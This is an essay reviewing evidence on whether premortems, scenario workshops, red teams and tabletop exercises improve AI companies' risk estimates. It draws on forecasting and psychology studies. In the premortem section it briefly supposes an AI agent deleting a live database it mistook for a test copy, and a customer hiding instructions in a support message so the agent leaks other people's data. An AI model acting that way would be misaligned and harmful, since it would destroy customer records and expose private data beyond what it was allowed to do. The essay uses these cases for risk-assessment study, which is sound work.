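# Do Scenario Exercises About AI Disasters Improve Risk Judgment at AI Companies?

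## What a catastrophe exercise is and how to tell whether it helped

A catastrophe exercise is a planned session in which people describe, discuss or act out a possible disaster in order to judge its risk or prepare for it. Health departments hold these exercises for epidemics and chemical releases, and project teams hold them before committing to a plan. Companies that build advanced AI systems hold them too, because criminals could misuse the systems or the systems could malfunction and cause damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to model such risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes such modeling as still at an early stage.

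It is hard to establish whether these sessions improve anyone's judgment. Most of the relevant research comes from weather forecasting, geopolitical forecasting, staff training and public health, so it applies to AI companies only to the extent that the tasks are similar. Even with perfect access to the companies, researchers could learn very little about whether estimates of a disaster's probability were any good, because such disasters are rare.

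### The main forms

A premortem, as described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), begins with a briefing on the plan. The leader then tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person spends a few minutes independently writing down why, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming rude. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. The procedure produces a list of possible failures but has no step for estimating how likely any of them is.

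A scenario workshop examines each failure in more detail. Participants build risk scenarios, which are ordered chains of events leading from a hazard to a specific harm. For example, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software) might receive an ambiguous instruction and delete a database that it has classed as a test copy, causing a hospital to lose its patient records. The group can then estimate how likely each step is and work out a probability for the whole chain. Touzet and colleagues argue that both scenarios and estimates are necessary, because decision-makers need estimates to weigh the risk against costs and benefits, and estimates made without scenarios leave out parts of the risk.

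Threat modelling means working out who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. For the theft of customer data through an agent, the team would ask who wants the data, how that person could slip instructions to the agent, and what access the agent would need to follow them. Touzet and colleagues use the term only when an adversary, such as a cybercriminal or a terrorist group, intends harm, but it is sometimes used more loosely to cover accidents too. A team may or may not attach probabilities to the requirements it identifies.

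A red team is a group of people assigned to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses. A red-team test shows whether a particular attack succeeded under particular conditions. This is firmer evidence than a discussion can produce, but it does not establish the probability of harm. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about tests of what AI models can do. Scores on those tests are only inputs to a risk estimate, because they leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack turns into damage. A successful break-in by a red team leaves the same questions open.

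A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion or role-play in which participants respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. It differs from a drill, in which staff carry out the operations. Between 2003 and 2006, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran 31 tabletop exercises with American state and local health departments, which they describe in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007). Exercise programmes of that period aimed to assess capabilities, train staff and build relationships. The main product is a rehearsed response, which might help a company a good deal without teaching it anything about how likely the crisis is.

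### A group that moves from 4% to 9%

Suppose eight employees of an AI company estimate the chance that giving an AI agent access to live systems, which serve real customers, will cause serious harm within six months. They agree beforehand on what counts as serious harm. Each writes down a probability, and the median is 4%. They then hold a catastrophe exercise and estimate again, and the median is 9%.

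The group has clearly changed its mind. The change is probably for the better if the group had been underrating the danger, but the exercise has done damage if 4% was about right. An exercise could also affect more than the median. It might widen the range of failures the group considers. It might make the group's probabilities more coherent, better calibrated or better at distinguishing dangerous cases from harmless ones. Or it might improve the company's decision about the agent.

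The range of failures is the easiest to observe, since one can count the entries on a list before and after the exercise. But a count doesn't measure how useful the entries are. Twenty new entries would improve nothing if existing safeguards already covered them, while a single useful entry can improve a plan. Klein describes a premortem on software for military planners in which a man who had been silent through the kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. The plan improved without anyone estimating a probability. This story comes from the inventor of the method, and it shows only that such an improvement can happen, not how often it does.

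Coherence means that a set of probabilities agrees with the rules of probability. Suppose an employee puts the chance of serious harm at 4%, then splits it into three kinds that don't overlap and cover every case, giving 3% to data theft, 3% to destructive errors and 2% to long outages. The parts add up to 8%. The employee can fix this by raising the total to 8% or by shrinking the parts until they add up to 4%. Either change makes the estimates coherent, but at most one of the two totals can match the real rate.

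People whose judgments are more coherent do tend to be more accurate, to some extent. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) notes that most earlier studies found only weak links between the two. It reports that "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in large geopolitical forecasting tournaments, equalled or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on every laboratory measure of coherence. Yet most superforecasters missed the answer to a basic problem about a disease that 1% of women have and a test that detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has the disease is just under 8%. Only 40% of the superforecasters came within a percentage point of that answer, against 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The paper also cites studies in which giving more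 weight to coherent forecasters made a group's combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. This is a good reason to measure coherence when choosing whom to listen to, but weaker evidence that an exercise that makes people's probabilities more coherent will also make them more accurate.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell about half the time when forecasters gave it a probability of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave it less than 20%. The forecasters could discriminate between wet and dry days, but they were poorly calibrated because their probabilities were far too high.

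The reverse failing, good calibration without discrimination, matters more for rare disasters. Imagine 100 launches of AI agents, four of which end in serious harm. An employee who says 4% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and cannot say which launch to stop. A colleague says 20% for ten of the launches and 5% for the other ninety, and all four harmful launches are among the ten. The colleague's numbers are wrong for both groups, since the true rates are 40% and zero, but most companies would still prefer the colleague's advice. Statisticians therefore divide accuracy into two parts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) characterises accurate forecasts of every type by a lack of systematic mistakes and a high information content. The second property is called resolution and is closely related to discrimination.

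We need a group's estimates for several launches to tell whether an exercise improved its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell riskier launches from safer ones. A shift in one median from 4% to 9% isn't enough, because the group might raise all its estimates by the same amount after an alarming session.

### When a better estimate changes a decision

Better probabilities help a company only if it acts on them. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy as saying that forecasts have no value of their own but gain it by influencing users' decisions. In the standard model of that influence, a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. The expected loss without the precaution is p times L, so the precaution is worth paying for when p is greater than C/L. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*,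 a guide from the European weather-forecasting centre, gives the same rule.

If having a person approve each of the agent's actions costs $500,000 over the six months and would prevent a loss of $10 million, the threshold is 5%, and the move from 4% to 9% changes the decision. If the loss would be $50 million, the threshold falls to 1%, and the company should have paid for the approvals before anyone held an exercise. If it would be $2.5 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and the exercise makes no practical difference even if 9% is exactly right.

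Moving an estimate across the threshold can also make the decision worse. If the true rate is 4%, the company in the first example now spends $500,000 to avert an expected loss of $400,000. If the true rate is 9%, staying at 4% would have saved the company $500,000 but left it facing an expected loss of $900,000. The second mistake costs $400,000 on net, four times as much as the first. Because of asymmetries like this, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, accepts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is expensive, as with fog at airports. For an AI company, it seems better to report the probability it believes and lower the threshold for acting, since different teams will use the same number for decisions with different costs.

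Forecasts can become more accurate without becoming more useful. Murphy wrote in 1993 that the relation between the quality of forecasts and their value is nonlinear, and that higher quality may even go with lower value unless the several aspects of quality are taken into account. A group could raise its accuracy score by improving estimates that are far from any decision threshold, while its estimates get worse in the few cases where the company has a real choice.

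### Changed minds and satisfied participants

Organisations rarely measure any of this, and usually ask participants what they thought of the session. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) searched for studies on how to run such exercises well and found 15 that met their criteria. Ten described a single exercise, and the evidence came largely from participant surveys, debriefings and the organisers' own reflections. Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research.

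Surveys of participants are not enough to show whether an exercise helped, because satisfaction barely tracks learning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) combined 34 studies of workplace training. How much trainees liked a course had a correlation of 0.02 with what they had learned by its end and 0.07 with their later job performance. Ratings of the course's usefulness had somewhat higher correlations, 0.26 and 0.18, but these are based on only six and three results. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance. Workplace trainees return to a job where they find out whether the skill works, but people who have rehearsed an AI disaster may never get that feedback, so there is little reason to expect their ratings to be more informative.

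Greater certainty doesn't show that the exercise helped either. In three studies reported in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people discussed a decision with others and then made it alone. Discussion consistently raised their confidence, but in the two studies that used sports predictions it did not improve accuracy, calibration or resolution. Heath and Gonzalez suggest that people grow surer because they have had to explain themselves, and in the third study confidence rose even when people built a case for their position alone. Predicting a match is very different from estimating the chance of a disaster, and confidence in a choice is different from the probability one assigns to harm. But explaining how things could go wrong is most of what happens in a catastrophe exercise, so the eight employees may well feel surer of 9% than they did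 of 4%, whichever number is closer to the truth.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of an extra afternoon's thought. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) avoided this problem in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, which tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence organisations had been recommending without rigorous tests of whether it worked. They gave the same probability task to analysts who had just trained in the technique and to others from the same cohort who had not. For the AI company, the equivalent would be a second group of employees who spend the same time on the same documents without the exercise.

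### Scoring 4% against 9%

With a comparison group in place, one still needs a way to mark the answers. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Brier defined it for n occasions, each with r possible outcomes:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. When there are only two outcomes, harm and no harm, a forecaster who gives harm a probability of p scores 2p² if harm does not occur and 2(1 − p)² if it does.

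| Estimate of harm | Score if no harm occurs | Score if harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (before the exercise) | 0.0032 | 1.843 |
| 9% (after the exercise) | 0.0162 | 1.656 |

Brier designed the score so that forecasters would have no reason to misreport their beliefs. Someone who can't tell one occasion from another does best by stating the long-run frequency every time. Discrimination also improves the score. Over the 100 imagined launches, the employee who always says 4% averages 0.077, and the colleague whose numbers are badly calibrated but informative averages about 0.061, which is better.

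The score is close to useless for the single question that the eight employees answered. If six months pass without serious harm, the original estimate of 4% scores better than 9% by 0.013, but this would happen 91% of the time even if 9% were exactly right. If harm does occur, 9% scores better by 0.187, which would happen 4% of the time even if the original estimate were correct.

More questions would help. Suppose the true rate is 4%. The earlier estimate then scores better by 0.013 on 96% of questions and worse by 0.187 on the other 4%, so its average advantage is 0.005 per question. The standard deviation of the advantage across questions is 0.039, so the standard error of the average over n independent questions is 0.039 divided by the square root of n. An advantage of 0.005 equals two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck, when n is about 250.

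Even with 250 questions, the observed difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 500 questions. A company that faced one such question every six months would need 125 years to collect 250. The general formula is n = 16q(1 − q)/d², where n is the number of questions, q is the true rate and d is the gap between the two estimates. For a rarer disaster, with estimates of 0.1% and 0.2% and the lower one correct, the formula gives about 16,000 questions.

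The questions must also be independent, but questions about one company's launches rarely are. If the same AI model runs every agent, one flaw could cause harm in a dozen places, and those dozen harms would provide little more information than one.

Forecasting research avoids these difficulties by asking about events that are more common and resolve sooner. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. That is fewer events than the 250 the hypothetical company would need, but with questions of this kind, researchers can detect the effect of even a short intervention. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that, across a four-year series of tournaments, less than an hour of training improved participants' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained control group.

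Disasters are too rare to show directly whether a catastrophe exercise helped, so evaluators have to use proxies. A company could, for instance, ask its employees to forecast minor incidents or the results of tests it has yet to run. Pooling all these forecasts would provide a respectable number of questions, but the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and bias the result toward whatever occurs most often in the sample. At an AI company, the most common cases would be small, familiar faults, and skill at predicting those may not extend to a kind of failure the company has never seen.

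## Listing failures by imagining they have already happened

A company can guard against a new kind of failure only if somebody thinks of it first. Asking a team what might go wrong can miss failures, because people who have put months into a plan tend to believe in it, and those with doubts may keep quiet. In a premortem, the leader instead tells the team that the plan has failed and asks them to explain why. Explaining a future event as though it had already happened is called prospective hindsight.

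### The procedure and the reasons for it

Klein's article covers the method in two pages, so organisations that adopted it had to work out many details. Contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, tried a premortem shortly after the article appeared and then made the practice routine. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by an association of US Department of Energy contractors, describes their version and gives a reason for most of the steps. The eight employees in the earlier example could follow this version before giving an AI agent access to live systems.

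Organizers first choose when to hold the session and whom to invite. EFCOG recommends holding it early, when naming a risk is less likely to sound like criticism of a colleague, but not so early that nobody understands the plan. It also suggests adding a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who will question the team's assumptions. For the agent, this could be someone from customer support who knows what customers type.

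A senior member of the team then briefs everyone on the plan. At Savannah River the briefing covers the first period of operation as well as construction, so that the team can still change the design to remove flaws that would appear only in use. The AI company's briefing should likewise cover the full six months and explain what the agent can read and change, who watches it, and how staff can stop it.

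Next, the leader announces the failure. In NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for American weather service staff taken from an earlier book by Klein, the leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other, but not its cause. EFCOG's facilitator describes lawsuits, dismissals and former teammates who avoid each other's eyes in the street. These vivid details are meant to get everyone to accept that the plan failed. Someone who points out a weakness is then answering the leader's question and doesn't have to argue that the plan is bad. The AI company's leader might say that six months have passed and the agent has caused serious harm. It would be wise to leave the harm unspecified, since a leader who mentions a data leak will probably get eight lists about data leaks.

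Everyone then writes in silence. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes and moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at once. It warns that in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people dominate, while others follow them, go off on a tangent or start solving a problem. Silence also gives people time to write down the awkward things that Klein wants people to raise. An engineer might write that the company widened the agent's permissions to meet a launch date and never narrowed them.

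The team members then take turns reading out one reason each. If the first speaker read out a whole list, the next might have nothing left to add, and EFCOG wants everyone to have a share in the result. Klein has the project manager go first but doesn't explain why. Presumably others find it easier to mention a weakness once the manager has admitted one.

Klein leaves the search for remedies to the project manager. At Savannah River the whole team looks for them, because the expertise is spread across the team. Each person can then put three stickers on the risks that worry them most. This sets priorities quickly, but it doesn't measure probability, because a risk can get many stickers for being likely or just for being horrible.

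Duplicate entries on the list also need to be merged before anyone counts them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rule for sorting AI incidents that works equally well for imagined ones. Two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same concrete measure would detect or prevent both. "Be more careful" does not count as a measure. Suppose one employee writes that the agent deleted a live database it had mistaken for a test copy, and another writes that it wiped customer records after misreading an instruction. These count as one entry because requiring a person to approve every deletion would prevent both. If a third employee writes that a customer hid instructions in a support message and got the agent to send out other people's data, that is a separate entry because approving deletions would not prevent it.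 The paper also has a preference for naming the concrete defect over the failure to detect it. This is useful in a premortem because "we didn't test enough" can be added to any disaster and doesn't help the company decide what to test.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have used premortems in the US government, quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. They feared that news of the exercise would leak and undermine support for the strategy, and that some participants would use the exercise to weaken the plan. An AI company has similar reasons for discretion. But it needs a written list to check later against what went wrong, so a record with few readers seems better than none.

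### The 30% figure

The usual scientific argument for the premortem is Klein's statement that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He credited the finding to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

Collins reports in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 research gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so they could not tell whether more of them were correct. A team that would normally list ten causes of failure might list thirteen, but the extra three may not be useful.

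The stronger claim has spread widely. A Harvard Business Review guide to project management reprints the sentence from Klein, and Sutton (2018) quotes it in *Why you need a time machine to make big decisions*. The claim also appears in two guides for people who build AI systems. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the figure with the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) omits that word but still describes a greater ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education turns the figure into a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes. This is a claim about prediction, and it has no basis in the research as Collins describes it.

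A premortem asks the team to imagine itself in the future and to treat the failure as certain, and either instruction could produce the extra reasons. Collins's summary emphasises certainty. Sutton, drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, gives a plausible explanation: it is easier to imagine the detailed causes of one outcome than to imagine many possible outcomes and explain each of them. If this is right, the imagined date matters little, and a leader who softens the announcement to "suppose the agent might fail" removes the part that helps.

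Two experiments compared the premortem with imagining the worst case. Among 72 members of university organisations who evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure or solutions people produced. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, people produced more reasons with the premortem. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with enough time might try both.

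### Lower confidence in the plan

Experiments have more consistently found that a premortem makes people less confident. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, one wrote a critique, and one served as a control. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

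The eight employees' second estimate may depend on when the leader asks for it. The median might be 9% just after they list the failures, but back near 4% an hour later, once they have written a remedy under each one. Both estimates could be reasonable, because the later one is for a plan that includes the remedies. The leader should ask for one estimate for the plan as it stood and another for the plan with the remedies the company has agreed to adopt.

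*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, found the same drop in confidence when students considered a university's plan for handling a security breach. The plan gave people five days to change their email passwords. Of 53 students, some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest, the control group, did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure differed in confidence from the control group. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in a group lowered confidence no more than working alone, although a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

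*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a similar result from a much larger set of studies. The three preregistered studies and a pilot included a total of 2,345 people recruited online. Participants predicted basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or solved anagrams (85). Those who first explained an imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who had explained an imagined success.

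These results do not show that the lower confidence was an improvement, because nobody knows how likely the students' flu plan was to succeed. Veinott and colleagues and Keysor and colleagues also gave everyone within each experiment the same plan, so they could not tell whether a premortem helps people distinguish bad plans from good ones by lowering confidence more in the bad ones. It may lower confidence in every plan, because just imagining an event can make it seem more likely.

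*Insightful or Wishful*, by Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, did compare confidence with what happened afterwards. The researchers asked 481 American trial lawyers in 44 states to choose a case due for trial, state the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving it. Before giving the probability, 212 of them were supposed to list reasons why they might fall short. The other 269 were not asked for reasons first. The researchers telephoned the lawyers again after the cases had ended.

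Listing reasons did not change average confidence, which was 64.3% in both groups. The lawyers as a whole achieved their goals 57% of the time. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their answers, an average effect larger than about four percentage points in either direction is unlikely. In both groups, lawyers who put their chances above 60% were clearly overconfident. The groups differed only among lawyers who gave themselves less than a 45% chance, where those who had not listed reasons were too pessimistic and those who had were well calibrated. This difference may well be a fluke, since it comes from comparing 27 lawyers with 38 in one of several confidence ranges.

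This study did not test the premortem, because the lawyers considered why they *might* fail without imagining that they had already lost, and they worked alone. Many also made little effort. Of those asked in advance, 18 gave no reason, and about two-fifths of the lawyers who gave reasons gave only one. A full premortem requires more of participants and might achieve more. Still, the lawyers were professionals judging their own real cases, with known outcomes, and the studies of flu plans and passwords offer no comparable evidence that a premortem improves calibration.

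*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports an experiment in which two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. A company mainly concerned about overconfident estimates might do better to spend a few minutes on that kind of training and use the premortem to find failures.

In follow-up interviews, about 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had done so by the standard they had set beforehand. The eight employees agreed in advance on what counts as serious harm, and they should put that definition in writing because they may otherwise remember a more lenient one six months later.

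### What gets onto the list

The best evidence that premortems produce better lists comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. According to Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, 51 of them used a premortem and 50 used brainstorming. All the teams had to plan the addition of a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

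A panel of senior faculty then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk counted as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found significantly more of these, and the panel judged their changes to the plan more effective. The scenario came from a real project that had run into severe problems its planners had not foreseen, and the premortem teams were also better at naming those problems.

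That last result is the most relevant to AI disasters because the experimenters had something close to an answer key. But it rests on one historical case, and the team sizes imply only about 17 to 25 independent groups. It is also unclear which part of the method helped. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people produced fewer unique ideas when brainstorming in groups than when brainstorming alone. If the brainstorming teams talked from the beginning, some of the premortem's advantage may have come from the silent writing, which a company could use without imagining any failure.

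Auditors looking for fraud face a problem closer to predicting AI misuse, since they must guess what a dishonest person would try. Dickinson describes a 2009 experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, in which a premortem helped identify more and better risks than brainstorming did.

The Savannah River review covers almost eight years of routine use, in which 39 premortems yielded 1,232 risks. Sessions took about three hours and produced an average of 32 risks each, with a low of 11 and a high of 60. EFCOG also traced the source of the entries for projects that later compiled a formal risk register, and found that 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) had come from the premortem.

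The 74% covers only risks that the premortem or the later reviews found, so it doesn't show that a premortem finds three-quarters of all risks. The premortem also came first, so it got credit for every obvious risk, and the later reviews could add only what was left. No comparison group of projects started with a different method.

The other 112 risks came from later reviews in which the team went through the project activity by activity, often using lists of typical risks. EFCOG found that these reviews identified serious and minor risks in about the same proportions as the premortems. About a fifth of the premortem risks were in the two most serious categories, so the premortems probably missed around 20 such risks. An AI company should therefore follow its premortem with a systematic review of each system the agent can reach and each action it can take.

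People doing premortems also tend to list causes other than their own mistakes. In experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, people explaining their own imagined failures blamed causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more often than their own skill or effort. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the first reason each lawyer gave. Of these reasons, 37.5% concerned the facts of the case and 24.8% the judge or jury. Only 3.2% concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers, including those on the opposing side.

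Two examples in Klein's article also fit this pattern. In a premortem on a billion-dollar environmental project, one executive blamed the failure on the chief executive's retirement and another on a government agency's change of policy. Such causes can be real, and a company can sometimes prepare for them. But if an employee of the AI company writes that "an unusually skilled attacker got in", the team learns little about what to change. "We let the agent read messages from strangers and send email without approval" describes the same disaster in terms of decisions the company can change. The leader could ask everyone to include at least one cause that the people in the room control. This seems an easy remedy, although Gandhi and colleagues did not test it.

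### From the list to the plan

Even a good list of possible failures reduces risk only if the team changes its plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, observed ten teams (68 people) that held premortems early in a year-long game project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams simplified their designs.

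There was no comparison group, so teams without a premortem might have cut even less. But the result is plausible, because a team can write down a remedy such as "communicate better" without giving anything up, whereas removing levels means losing part of the game it wanted to make. The AI company would face the same choice. It could respond to its list by adding alerts and a monthly review, and still leave the agent with permission to delete customer records. The leader could raise this choice directly by asking which of the listed failures, if any, would be reason enough to withhold that permission.

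Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether premortems changed behaviour. Participants had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating a prediction, before they stated their confidence (or afterwards, in the anagram pilot). Those who had done a premortem were no more likely to use this chance. These were individuals making sports predictions or pursuing personal goals, with no colleagues to hold them to a remedy. A project team may well behave differently. In a premortem Klein describes, a senior executive suggested that a research project had failed because there was no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly revised the plan.

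Army cadets also performed better with a premortem in a field test. In small teams, 52 cadets planned and carried out six timed exercises, half of them with a short premortem and half with the standard military method of evaluating a plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or act. This is the most encouraging result on behaviour because it concerns what teams did rather than how they felt about their plans. However, the tasks were short and physical, and the cadets learned almost at once whether a plan had worked. A company that changes an agent's permissions may wait months to learn whether the change prevented anything.

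Repeating the exercise might help with that delay. Dickinson proposes a "midmortem", a second session halfway through a project. The idea builds on Connie Gersick's observation of eight task forces, which settled into a routine after their first meeting and became open to new approaches around the midpoint. The only support for the midmortem is feedback from 14 executive MBA students. For the agent, though, a session after three months could still be useful because the employees would have logs of what it had done and would not have to rely on imagination alone.

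### Imagined failures and recorded ones

Other companies' failures can serve the same purpose before launch. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system, described in *RiskLens*, that matches a planned AI product with past AI incidents. The language model GPT-4o labels each of the system's 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products with eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A ranking model then scores the incidents by how many features they share with the new product and how similar the descriptions are. The user sees the top five incidents, generated scenarios of how something similar could happen to the new product, and suggestions for preventing it.

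A team might not think of some of these matches unaided. The system matched a digital wallet that stores receipts with an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account details. The products have little in common, but a wallet could expose its customers' data in the same way. A method that compared only the wording of the descriptions matched the wallet with a dispute about the images used to train an image generator.

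Tang and colleagues tested these matches mainly with GPT-4o as the judge. It chose the system's suggestion over the simpler method's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking model, so the system was trained to produce matches that GPT-4o would rate highly. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some evidence that GPT-4o can judge which incidents look relevant, but it doesn't show whether seeing those incidents helps a team anticipate what will go wrong.

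The test with users doesn't settle that either. Twenty-one graduate students and researchers each drew a diagram of how they would assess the risks of a product, explored the suggested incidents, and revised the diagram if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness, rigour and confidence. However, these gains are self-reported, there was no control group, and Tang and colleagues state that the results do not isolate the effect of the recommendations.

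Tang and colleagues did not compare incidents with a premortem, so the choice between them has to be based on what each can supply. A recorded incident is hard to dismiss as far-fetched because it happened, and it often includes details that an imagined failure lacks. But a collection of incidents can only contain kinds of failure that have already occurred and been reported. It is likely to miss the most for new kinds of product. In the collection behind RiskLens, autonomous agents made up 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18% of those added over the following twenty months, so the eight employees would have only a short history to search for precedents.

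They can use both sources, and the order may matter. EFCOG suggests that the facilitator may present case histories of failed projects when announcing the failure, before anyone writes. Vivid cases might help a reluctant team take the exercise seriously, but they could also lead all eight employees to list similar failures. In the RiskLens study, participants drew their own diagrams first and saw the incidents afterwards. This order looks better for the AI company because the employees' first lists would stay independent of one another, and the company could see which failures the incidents had added.

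## Why an imagined disaster comes to seem more likely

In several of the premortem experiments, people who imagined that a plan had failed became less confident in it. They may have noticed real weaknesses, but people also tend to judge an event more likely after picturing it, even if they have learned nothing new about it. The eight employees' median estimate could therefore rise from 4% to 9% without anyone finding a reason for the increase.

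### Treating the disaster as a fact

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that one of the two candidates had won. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, although imagining the result could not have taught either group anything about the voters.

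In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but they did not predict a better season record. The effect may therefore depend on what people are estimating. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference. If premortems work the same way, the leader's announcement of failure could make failure seem more likely to employees before anyone has written down a cause.

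Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and offered a different account. To explain how an event could have happened, a person has to assume temporarily that it did. While assuming this, the person asks how well the evidence fits the event and neglects to ask whether it fits something else just as well. Koehler argues that this changes how people frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further evidence they look for.

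Suppose the leader of a premortem asks employees to imagine that the agent has caused serious harm. One employee remembers that it once misread an instruction during testing, which now looks like an early warning. If the leader had asked why the agent had worked well for six months, the same employee might have remembered that a colleague caught the mistake within minutes. Both memories are accurate, but in a premortem the leader asks only for the first kind. When the leader then asks for the probability of harm, the employee has just thought of reasons to expect it and hasn't searched in the same way for evidence of safety.

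Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. This is a problem for the premortem, because its instruction to treat the failure as certain is also the most likely reason it produces longer lists.

The effect can also last. In an experiment described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people who had explained a theory about social behaviour were still more confident in it a week later. A company therefore can't count on avoiding the effect by collecting estimates the next morning. In their own three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second plausible outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first. This supports Koehler's account, since a bias caused by neglecting alternatives should shrink when people consider one.

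Just naming an outcome sometimes seems to be enough to make people judge it more likely. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, showed 30 undergraduates pairs of words and asked what percentage of people, shown only the first word, would think of the second before any other. The average estimate was 49.6%, while the true average was 9.4%. For pairs with a true rate of about 4%, estimates averaged about 62%. Koriat and colleagues think that seeing the answer draws attention to whatever connects it to the first word. For example, someone who sees "knife" paired with "bread" thinks of slicing and forgets how many people would have said "fork".

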